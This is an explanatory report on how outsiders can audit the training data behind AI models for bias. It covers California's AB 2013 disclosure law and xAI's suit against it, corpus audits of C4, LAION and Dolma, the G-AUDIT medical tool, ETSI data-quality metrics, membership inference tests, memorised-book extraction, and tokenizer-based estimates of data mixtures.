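California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets for any generative system they have released to Californians, or substantially updated, since the start of 2022. Unlike the EU rule, the law therefore already applies to GPT-4o mini. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), lists the 12 topics a summary must cover, including who owns the datasets or where they came from, how many data points they contain, when the developer collected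 them, whether they include copyrighted works or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

Unlike the EU template, AB 2013 also requires developers to state whether they cleaned or otherwise processed the data, and why. A full answer would describe the quality filters. But the Institute for Law & AI observes that the law does not require developers to report on bias or on measures against it. A "high-level" answer about cleaning can also omit how a filter affected anyone.

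PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) described the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and generalised. OpenAI's document lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. It covers OpenAI's systems together, so nobody could use it to compare the training data of GPT-4o mini, which made women younger, with that of an OpenAI model that did not. Such a comparison would be one way to look for the cause.

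Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued over California's training-data law in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that the law unconstitutionally takes its property by forcing it to reveal trade secrets, compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. He found that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which heard the case on 18 November. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so the duty to publish remains in force.

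California's lawyers defend the law partly by arguing that it helps people assess where a system's biases might come from. They also argue that it requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. These two arguments are in tension because a more general summary is easier to defend against a trade-secret claim but gives an auditor less information about bias.

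Legal experts told Transformer that a ruling for xAI could also undermine other disclosure laws, including ones not yet passed (*The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*). In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California, the Knight Institute asks the court to apply a relaxed test to laws that require accurate information about commercial products. If the court agrees, states would have more room to require the detail that AB 2013 lacks.

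### What a list of contents leaves out

More detailed lists of what datasets contain might not be enough. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that knowing a dataset's contents reveals little about why the developer included them or how anyone could contest the choice. His main example is web crawling. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own crawlers, and outsiders don't know how these find new pages or which pages they collect first. Research on other crawlers has found that their methods for doing this can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Orr adds that developers improvise when assembling datasets but document the process as if it had been orderly, so readers don't learn that other choices were possible.

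Orr mainly wants to hold companies to account, and the companies' reasons matter a great deal for that. An auditor tracing a bias can often do without those reasons, since a filter removes the same pages whatever its designer intended. But the auditor must know that the filter existed and what it removed, which a list of what remained in the corpus can't show, however detailed it is.

Developers' decisions about testing are similarly hidden. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that no rule makes them disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. A version for bias might cover the quality filters, the instructions to raters and the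 rule for choosing among trained candidate models. Developers could describe all of these without publishing any training documents, and auditors would at least know which steps to test.

### Why developers keep their data secret

xAI's case rests on competition. Its lawyers contend that datasets are valuable because they are not public, and that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about what to collect. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the law, objects in CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming as its own secret the personal data and copyrighted material it obtained from other people. That doesn't fully answer xAI, since a selection of public material can still be valuable to a competitor. IBM's score of 95 is better evidence that a commercial developer can afford to be open. But IBM sells mainly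 to other businesses, and in the index, the four companies that do so earned about five times as many points for disclosing data, computing power and other inputs as the rest did. Their customers may expect such information, while people who use a free chatbot rarely ask for it.

Copyright gives developers a more immediate reason not to disclose their training data. Anthropic settled one lawsuit over its training data for $1.5 billion, and Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reported three new cases against the makers of Grok in November 2026. A developer that names its sources may help future plaintiffs, and Orr believes that such lawsuits have encouraged secrecy. Privacy also limits disclosure. Web pages and users' conversations contain personal details, so a company that published its whole corpus could expose people who never agreed to it.

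These are all better reasons to withhold a corpus than to withhold statistics about it. A rival would gain little from knowing what share of the engineers in OpenAI's training data are women, and that number does not identify an author or a private person. Counts for very small groups could still expose individuals, and someone would have to choose which groups and occupations to count. But neither law requires such statistics. The EU summary mostly helps people enforce copyright and data protection rights, and they want to know whether a developer used a particular work or record, not how the whole corpus portrays a group.

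### Confidential access and court orders

A company can also disclose information to a regulator or an auditor and keep it from everyone else. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Cofone's proposal to give auditors code under confidentiality agreements could extend to training data. An auditor working inside the company could search the corpus, compare checkpoints and publish only the resulting figures. This would avoid most objections about trade secrets, copyright and privacy, but the public would have to trust the auditor's work without being able to repeat it.

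If OpenAI never measured how its corpus or early checkpoints portray older women, document requests would not be enough. The AI Office would need someone to run new tests on the corpus and checkpoints, and it is unclear whether the office would use its powers to trace a gap like the one in the resumes.

One advantage of lawsuits over public summaries is that the other side has a strong reason to challenge incomplete answers. In a copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used for training. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reported that, at a hearing in September 2026, the judge said the likelihood that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". By contrast, a developer that omits something from its EU summary may face no challenge unless a regulator or a volunteer happens to notice.

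The information a court orders a company to disclose depends on the claim. The copyright holders suing Meta want to know which works it copied, which has little to do with how its models describe people. The patients suing UnitedHealth object to denials of care, so the March 2026 order for internal documents focused on how the company used and supervised nH Predict. Someone suing over discrimination would have grounds to ask for error rates by group, and perhaps for the related training records. But the parties' lawyers and experts might have to keep this material confidential, in which case other researchers studying the model would learn nothing from it.

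## What can be learned by examining the training data?

If a court or regulator gave an auditor a company's whole training corpus, the auditor could carry out a corpus audit. Researchers have for years audited corpora that anyone can download. They have measured how these corpora portray different groups, and in one case they found that a filter removed some people's writing far more often than other people's. It is much harder to tell from a corpus what a model learned from it.

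### Documentation

The easiest way to learn about a dataset is to read what its makers wrote about it. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet that answers standard questions about how and why the makers collected the data. Datasheets work best for fairly small datasets that people have labelled by hand. In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues point out that some of the questions, such as whether each item has a label, were designed for such datasets, not for text scraped from the web. Other recommended details, such as who wrote the text, are often unavailable for web pages.

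In 2021, Emily Bender, Gebru and two co-authors gave the name "documentation debt" to the problem developers create when they build datasets that are undocumented and too large to document afterwards. Elazar and colleagues similarly argue that even if OpenAI or Google shared their training data, it is unclear where anyone would start examining it.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) attempts to supply some of the missing documentation for C4, a web corpus that Google researchers built to train a language model called T5. It recommends documenting where the text came from, what it contains, and what the filters removed. The public summaries required in the EU mostly cover where the text came from.

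### Counting and searching

Elazar and colleagues built a tool that can count features across an entire corpus, such as the number of documents from each website. It can also build an index, much like a search engine's, so that an auditor can find every document containing a phrase. They ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora used to train well-known models. The tool can process more than 35 terabytes on a single powerful computer.

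Simple counts can show whose writing a corpus contains. Dodge and colleagues found that 51.3 percent of 175,000 randomly chosen C4 pages were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States, and Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines each had at most 0.1 percent as many, although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. The real imbalance is probably smaller, because many foreign websites use American data centres.

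An auditor's result depends on what they choose to count. Elazar and colleagues found that more than half of the 2.3 billion captions in LAION-2B-en, a collection of web images, had the same text as another caption. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) reports that nearly 30 percent of the image-text pairs in the same collection are duplicates. The figures probably differ because different pictures can share a caption. The caption "Front Cover", for example, appears about a million times.

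Researchers also need to check the results of automatic searches by hand. Elazar and colleagues searched for phone numbers by their pattern of digits, then inspected 100 matches from each corpus. Every match in a collection of scientific papers was a real phone number, but only 7 percent of the matches in the LAION captions were.

### Measuring which words go together

To find out how a corpus portrays a group, auditors often count which words appear near each other. Common words appear near almost everything, so researchers compare the count with what chance would produce. One standard measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

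PMI(x, y) = log2[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

Here p(x) is the share of sentences that contain word x, p(y) is the share that contain word y, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both. A PMI of zero means the words appear together as often as chance predicts. Each additional point doubles that frequency, and a negative PMI means the words appear together less often than chance predicts.

A corpus of 1,000,000 sentences might contain "nurse" in 1,000 of them and "she" in 100,000. If the words were unrelated, about 100 sentences would contain both. If 300 do, the words appear together three times as often as expected, and their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log2(3), or about 1.58.

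Now suppose that "he" appears in 300,000 sentences, of which 300 also contain "nurse". That is the number expected by chance, so the PMI is zero. By this measure, nurses are associated with women in the corpus, although "he" and "she" appear with "nurse" equally often. A language model learns frequencies, so it might well use both pronouns equally often for nurses. PMI is useful for finding associations, but an auditor who wants to predict a model's output should also look at the raw counts.

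PMI is unreliable for rare words. If a job title appears only once in the invented corpus, in a sentence that happens to contain "she", its PMI with "she" is about 3.3, twice the figure for "nurse". PMI also doesn't account for grammar, so "She thanked the nurse" counts towards the association between "she" and "nurse" even if the nurse was a man.

Even so, researchers have found clear patterns in real corpora by counting words. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) used Elazar's tool to search Dolma, the open corpus used to train the OLMo model. They found that only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female terms than with male ones.

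Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned an ethnic group. Of these words, 73.2 percent were positive near "Jewish", compared with 65.7 percent near "Arab". The 7.5-point gap shrank to 4.5 points in New York Times articles and disappeared in Al Jazeera articles. Comparing sources this way can show an auditor which parts of a corpus contribute most to a skew. But the method can't distinguish an article that insults Arabs from one that reports an attack on them.

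### What filters remove

C4 began as a snapshot of the web that Common Crawl took in April 2019. The English part contained 1.4 trillion tokens, and Google's filters cut this to 156 billion. Most of the filtering rules look harmless, such as discarding lines that don't end in a punctuation mark, but one rule deleted every document containing any word on a blocklist of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them.

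Dodge and colleagues recreated the corpus without the blocklist to examine the roughly 30 million documents it had removed. They sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, containing 31 percent of the sample, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics.

The researchers then used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to measure how strongly mentioning an identity was associated with a document's removal. The association was strongest for words for sexual orientations. The researchers read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 50 that mentioned "gay", and judged 22 and 36 percent respectively to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex relationships and marriage. Most of the documents they read were therefore the kind the blocklist was meant to remove, but it also removed a good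 deal of ordinary writing about gay people.

The differences between dialects were larger.

| Variety of English | Share of documents removed by the blocklist | Share of the finished corpus |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |

These figures depend on a dialect classifier trained on geolocated tweets and census data on race. It classifies the language of a text, not its author, so an article in standard English by a Black journalist would probably count as White-aligned. The classifier may also be less accurate on long web pages than on tweets.

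The blocklist explains only part of the shortage of African American English in C4. If the dialect made up 0.07 percent of the corpus after the blocklist removed 42 percent of its documents, its share beforehand was only about 0.11 percent. Most of the shortage must have come from the web itself, the crawl, the other filters or the classifier's mistakes. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using a blocklist, and removing it would have been worthwhile, but the dialect would still have been rare in C4.

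To measure a filter's effect this way, an auditor needs the data from before and after filtering, or at least the original crawl and the filter. Few audits since 2021 have had such a comparison. Later researchers have mostly extended the work to more corpora, as Elazar and colleagues did. Dolma's developers used early results from that project while building their corpus, and found bugs in their software for removing duplicates.

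### Classifiers and samples

A blocklist misses insults made of polite words and can flag a medical article as pornography. A classifier, a model trained to sort text or images into categories, can take more context into account. The choice of method can change the result substantially. Elazar and colleagues measured toxic language in their corpora both ways. Depending on the corpus, a classifier marked between 1 and 16.5 percent of documents as toxic, while a word list marked between 0.01 and 16.6 percent.

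Much of the early work on image data concerned LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million web images with their alt text (the captions that websites provide for people who can't see the pictures). Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) audited the collection in *Multimodal datasets* and found images and captions containing depictions of rape, pornography, racist slurs and malign stereotypes. They did not establish how common this material was.

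Two years later, another team led by Abeba Birhane tested the hope that a larger sample of the web would contain proportionally less hateful content. For *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), they ran a hate-speech classifier over 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. They calculated a "hate content rate", the percentage of captions that scored above a chosen threshold for hateful, targeted or aggressive speech. The rate was higher in LAION-2B-en, the larger collection. But the classifier read only the captions, so it would have missed a degrading picture with a bland caption.

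*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) provides annotations for the entire dataset, which other researchers can search, so they no longer have to rely on samples.

LAION-400M may also contain bias from CLIP, the OpenAI model its makers used to decide which images to keep. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a caption, and OpenAI kept CLIP's training data private. Anyone can inspect the image-caption pairs that were kept, but if CLIP scored some groups' pictures lower than others, outsiders can't trace that bias to its source.

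### Political content in training data

More recent audits use large language models as classifiers. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the training data for three open model families leaned left or right. They chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia because these were trained on different corpora. They drew 200,000 random documents from most of the datasets and 500,000 from the largest, leaving out code, mathematics and text that wasn't in English. Two language models then labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

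| Dataset | Use in training | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, sample conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
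| DPO mix | OLMo 3, preferred answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Every dataset contained more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. The post-training data had less political content than the pre-training data but was more skewed, so an auditor who sampled only the pre-training corpus would have missed the most skewed material. The documents' positions on eight policy issues also correlated strongly with the models' positions, although Ceron and colleagues stress that this does not prove the training data caused them.

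The four pre-training corpora leaned the same way on all eight issues, even though different teams had filtered them. This suggests that the lean, unlike the blocklist's effect on dialects, comes mainly from English-language text on the web rather than from any one team's filters. However, the teams could all have shared a filtering habit that pushed the corpora in the same direction.

The direction is more certain than the exact percentages. When Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on news articles that people had already rated, it recognised 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. It labelled many of the others neutral, so the true ratios may be higher than the table suggests. Earlier research has found that language models tend to lean left, which might explain why the classifier is more likely to label left-leaning articles neutral.

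False alarms are also a problem, because political documents are rare. The classifier wrongly labelled 14 percent of the neutral news articles political. Its error rate on the corpora must have been lower, since it labelled only about 6 percent of Dolma 3 political, and most web pages are further from politics than news is. But if it mislabelled even 2 percent of the neutral pages, those pages would make up almost a third of the documents it called political. There is some independent support for the direction of the lean. The researchers also compared the number of articles from left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb. This comparison doesn't require a classifier, and it showed the same imbalance.

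This lean may not count as bias, because there is no agreed reference for the correct political balance of a corpus. Ceron and colleagues don't argue for an equal split. The left-leaning documents also tend to cover minority rights and renewable energy more, while the right-leaning ones have more about taxation, Christianity and guns.

### Reading by people

People recognise irony, quotation and context better than a word list can, so researchers use human judgements to check their automatic tools. But people can read only a tiny fraction of a corpus. Ceron and colleagues had two annotators read 200 documents from Dolma and record each document's position on the eight policy issues.

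Even careful readers disagree. The annotators' agreement averaged 0.655 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 means two people always agree and 0 means they agree only as often as they would by chance. It was 0.887 for environmental protection but only 0.483 for restrictive financial policy. A classifier can't be much more reliable than the human labels used to test it, so findings about the environment deserve more confidence than findings about financial policy.

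Small samples also leave wide margins of error. Dodge and colleagues judged 22 percent of 50 removed documents about lesbians to be inoffensive, but the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about an eighth to a third.

Rare material is even harder to find. Suppose one document in a million expresses a particular stereotype about older women engineers. A corpus the size of C4 would contain about 365 of them, but a random sample of 200,000 documents would have an 82 percent chance of containing none. Searching the whole corpus would work better if the auditor knew which words to look for.

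Training data is harder to examine in languages other than English. Elazar and colleagues analysed English corpora, Dodge and colleagues studied the English version of C4, and Ceron and colleagues discarded documents in other languages. An auditor who wanted to know how a multilingual model's training data portray women in Silesian would have few tools, since even language identification software works best on English.

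### Medical images and records

Medical datasets are easier to audit in one respect, because each item has a label, such as a diagnosis, and often comes with details about the patient and how the hospital collected the data. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration use these details in a tool called G-AUDIT. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) first described the tool in a preprint. G-AUDIT extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), a method for medical images, to text and tables. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported in July that the study had been published.

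G-AUDIT looks for possible shortcuts, patterns that let a model find the right answer for the wrong reason. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes skin images from a cancer clinic and a general clinic that used different cameras. The cancer clinic's images often included rulers, which doctors use to track the growth of tumours. A model trained on these images could learn to associate rulers and camera quality with cancer, then fail when a patient sends a photo from a phone.

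The tool gives each recorded attribute two scores. The first, utility, measures how much the attribute reveals about the label:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

Here A is the attribute, Y is the label and H is a measure of uncertainty. MI is mutual information, the average PMI over all combinations of attribute and label, weighted by how often each combination occurs. The second score, detectability, measures how well a separate model can infer the attribute from the image or record itself. Because a model can't exploit a pattern it can't detect, an attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high.

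Drenkow and colleagues tested G-AUDIT on 25,331 skin images from a public dataset, labelled malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the original size of the image were the most likely shortcuts. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, but a model could still recover the original height, probably because the height reflected the camera or clinic. An auditor who checked only age, sex and skin colour would have missed both shortcuts.

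The utility score of zero for skin colour means that skin colour reveals almost nothing about whether a lesion in the dataset is malignant. It doesn't mean that a model trained on these images would work equally well for everyone. If the dataset contained very few images of dark skin, the model could make more mistakes on dark skin even though the score was zero.

In a dataset of 5,201 passages from medical notes, chosen because they might contain stigmatising language, the medical specialty predicted the label better than race or sex did for two of the three tasks. But all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women, and about 95 percent of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that learned to use specialty as a shortcut could therefore still treat women or Black patients differently.

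To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial marker to the data, let models learn to associate it with a diagnosis, and then reversed the association. For markers about as informative as the strongest real attributes, performance fell by roughly 0.2 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was deliberately severe, and real shortcuts would usually do less harm. The researchers present G-AUDIT as a way to generate hypotheses, because legitimate medical clues can also score high and an expert has to distinguish them from shortcuts. The tool also can't test an attribute that nobody recorded, so if the dataset doesn't note which images contain a ruler, someone has to check the images.

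### Standard measures of data quality

In May 2026 the European standards body ETSI published 18 formulas for scoring datasets. The formulas, set out in *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (ETSI, 2026), cover qualities such as completeness, accuracy and anonymity, as well as two kinds of bias. According to *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026), the working group also built an open-source tool that calculates all the scores. Common formulas would make datasets easier to compare, but the bias scores can be misleading.

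ETSI measures "representation bias" by dividing one group's rate of favourable outcomes by another's, and treats a result below 0.8 as a warning sign. In a well-known dataset from the 1994 US census, 10.9 percent of women and 30.6 percent of men earned more than $50,000, so the score was 0.36. But women did earn less than men in 1994, so an accurate dataset could also fail the test. The score also doesn't depend on how many women the dataset contains. Women make up only a third of the records, and deleting nine-tenths of the women's records at random would leave the score about the same.

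The coverage score has the opposite weakness. ETSI gave the census data 100 percent because all five racial categories it expected were present. The score would be the same even if four of them had only one person each. ETSI concludes that assessing data quality is not a mechanical process and requires information from outside the dataset. For bias, that information would include the population the data should represent and how the developer plans to use the data.

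### From the corpus to the model

Even a thorough audit may examine the wrong data. Elazar and colleagues list models trained on nine of their ten corpora, but for six of the nine they warn that the developers did not use exactly the same version. The warning applies to GPT-2, the family that includes the model in which Guilbeault and colleagues found older age closely linked with men. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training data, and the most common public substitute is OpenWebText, a reconstruction made by outsiders. An auditor could count how OpenWebText portrays older women, but a match with the model's bias would only suggest that the bias came from the training data.

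Developers can also train on only part of a corpus or repeat some of it. OLMo trained on 2.46 trillion tokens from Dolma, which contains about three trillion, so a count of the whole corpus would include text that was not used in training. The Pile deliberately repeats some of its sources, and more than 60 percent of its documents are duplicates. If an auditor removed the duplicates before counting, the corpus would be cleaner, but the counts would less accurately reflect the text used to train the model.

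Even the exact training data would not reveal what a model learned from it. Text can pass on a trait that no reader would notice in it, and two models can respond differently to the same documents. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* describes a study in which Birhane and colleagues compared image models trained on LAION-400M with models trained on the larger LAION-2B-en. The larger dataset raised the probability that some large models would label Black men as criminals by 65 percent and Latino men by 69 percent, but it lowered that probability in some smaller models.

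## Can hidden training data be inferred from the finished model?

Few auditors will ever get a company's exact training data. But training leaves traces in the finished model, which researchers have used to infer whether a model learned from a particular document and which languages and sources made up its data. They have had much less success inferring how hidden data portray people.

### Testing for a single document

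Membership inference means trying to find out whether a given record was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) showed in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that it could work on classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. Their main concern was privacy. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, and a patient's presence in such data reveals something about them.

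The simplest test of whether a document was in a language model's training data uses the loss, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. Training lowers the loss on the text in the corpus, so a document should have a lower loss if the model was trained on it. The tester averages the loss over the document's tokens and guesses that the document was in the training data if the average is low enough. This requires the probability the model gave each token, which not every company provides.

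A low loss can also mean that the text is easy to predict. A standard software licence will have a low loss even if the model wasn't trained on that copy, while an unusual poem may still have a high loss after training. The tester therefore has to compare the document's loss with that of similar documents known to be outside the training data, or with its loss under another model trained without it.

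Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five such tests on the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a test rates a randomly chosen training document as more familiar than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. On the largest model, the loss test scored 0.513 across the whole Pile, and the best of the five scored 0.558. No test scored above 0.6 on any type of text except computer code.

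Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons. The models saw most documents only about once in an enormous corpus, so each document had little effect on them. The unseen documents also partly overlapped with the training data. On average, 32.5 percent of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia articles appeared in it.

### When the test detects the date

Some earlier studies had reported much better results. In WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, the training documents were Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the unseen ones were about events from 2023 onwards. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built classifiers that used only the documents, not a model. In a fair comparison, these should do no better than guessing. On WikiMIA, a simple word-counting classifier recognised 94.7 percent of the training documents while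 wrongly flagging 5 percent of the others. The best published test that used the model recognised 43.2 percent.

The blind classifiers won on all eight benchmarks that Das and colleagues examined. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, also found strong differences between the seen and unseen documents in all six datasets they checked. A bias auditor could mistake such differences for evidence of training. If a model predicted a forum's old sexist posts better than its recent ones, it might have trained on the old posts, or the forum's slang might have changed.

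*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a checkpoint saved during training to compare documents the model had already been trained on with documents it would be trained on later. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups did not differ in date or topic. None of the six tests for telling the groups apart did significantly better than guessing on Pythia models of any size tried.

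Results are somewhat better on newer models and other kinds of data. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 tests on the fully open OLMo 2 models, matching seen and unseen documents by vocabulary and, where possible, by quality and date. The best tests had an average AUC of 0.68, mostly because curated maths problems were easy to detect. On pre-training data, the best test that needed no labelled examples averaged only about 0.6. Deliberately mismatching the documents changed scores by as much as 0.42.

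### Stronger tests and their cost

Testers can do better by training reference models, some with the document and some without, and checking which group the target model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), and used 128 references for each attack. The AUC was still below 0.7 when they trained the target in the usual way, and only 0.553 for the largest model. It rose when they trained a model on the same data more than once. For one small model, the AUC was 0.620 after a single pass through the data and 0.744 after two passes through half as much data.

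Few auditors could afford to train dozens of matched reference models, a cost that *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes as prohibitive for large modern models. Earlier work had also overstated the method's success, according to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026). When a model generalises well and few of the candidate records were really in its training data, many more of the records the test flags are false alarms.

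Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much of a trace a document leaves in a model that trains on it once. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair. They then repeated a late stage of OLMo 2's training, on 50 billion tokens, with the chosen documents swapped in. They could compare the result with a run the model's developers had already released, which used the same data in the same order without the swaps.

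| What the tester compares the model with | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.566 at best | Not reported |
| A published checkpoint from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| The same stage, run in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The same run without the documents | 0.767 | 13 |

Even with the ideal comparison, the main test detected only 3.8 percent of the inserted documents when set to flag 1 percent of the unseen ones. If one candidate in 500 were in the training data, more than 99 percent of the flagged documents would be false alarms.

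Collections are much easier to detect. The last column of the table gives the number of pairs needed to detect training on a collection four times out of five. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues had also argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) that these tests work on language models only when testers pool many documents. This is encouraging for bias research because a stereotype is more likely to come from a large body of text than from one page. But the auditor would need documents of the same kind that the model had not seen and, ideally, a reference model trained on nearly the same data. No outsider has such a reference model for ChatGPT.

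Similar documents also cause a problem that pooling can't fix. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted became more predictable too, apparently because the model had been trained on other papers like them. This shift was almost twice as large as the extra effect of inserting a paper. A test could therefore suggest that a model was trained on a particular sexist website when it had only been trained on many others like it. A copyright claim based on that result would be false, but the result would still give a bias auditor a useful clue, although it would not identify the source.

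### Stronger proof that a document was present

To be used in court, a test of whether a model was trained on a document needs a known rate of false accusations. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can measure this rate for a commercial model, because nobody outside the company can retrain it without the disputed document. In the paper's hypothetical example, J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that was not trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, news and fan pages about him.

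They recommend planting evidence in advance instead. A publisher could add a random number to each article before posting it. Later, it would rank all the possible numbers by how predictable the model finds them. If the model never saw the article, the real number is no more likely to rank highly than any other, so

chance of a false accusation ≤ k / N

where N is the number of possible numbers and k is the lowest rank that the publisher will accept as proof. Accepting only the top 1 percent keeps the risk at or below 1 percent. Publishers can also watermark text by favouring certain words in a hidden pattern. Neither method helps with the billions of pages that people have already posted without such marks.

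Verbatim recall is the main proof that a model was trained on an existing text. If a model gave each correct token a 90 percent probability, it would reproduce a given 50-token passage only about once in 200 attempts (0.9^50 ≈ 0.5 percent). The probabilities are far lower for most unfamiliar text, so a long exact match almost always means that the model memorised the passage.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used this principle to test 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that long passages of books can also be recovered from four commercial models.

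If a model can recall a text, that proves the text was in its training data, though not where the developer got it. Failure to recall a text is very weak evidence that it was absent, because models forget or never memorise most of their training data. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a text could be extracted and how well membership inference worked on it.

Recalled passages would make a poor sample for a bias audit. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in the corpus, so an auditor who counted women engineers in recalled passages would mostly be studying famous books and copied pages.

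### Estimating the mix of languages and sources

An auditor may care less about individual documents than about the proportion of data from each language or type of source. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024) presents a way to estimate these proportions from a model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Companies often publish the tokenizer of a closed model so that customers can estimate their bills.

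Most tokenizers start with single bytes, which in English are usually single characters. During its own training, the tokenizer merges the most common pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token and repeats this tens of thousands of times, producing an ordered list of merges. In GPT-4o's list, a semicolon followed by a new line comes 52nd, which suggests that the tokenizer's training data contained a lot of computer code.

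Suppose a tokenizer learned from a mixture of English and code, and α is the share of English. In an invented sample of English, "t" is followed by "h" 20,000 times, and a semicolon is never followed by a new line. In an equally large sample of code, the counts are 4,000 and 8,000. If the tokenizer merged "t" and "h" first, that pair must have been at least as common in the mixture:

20,000α + 4,000(1 − α) ≥ 8,000(1 − α)

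So English made up at least a sixth of the data. Each further merge adds more inequalities like this one, and Hayase and colleagues use software to find the proportions that fit them best.

They checked the method on tokenizers they had trained themselves on known mixtures. Their average errors convert to roughly these typical errors, in percentage points:

| Mixture | Random guessing | Their method |
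|---|---|---|
| Ten languages | 12 | 0.015 |
| Five programming languages | 20 | 0.06 |
| Five kinds of source, such as books and web pages | 20 | 1.3 |
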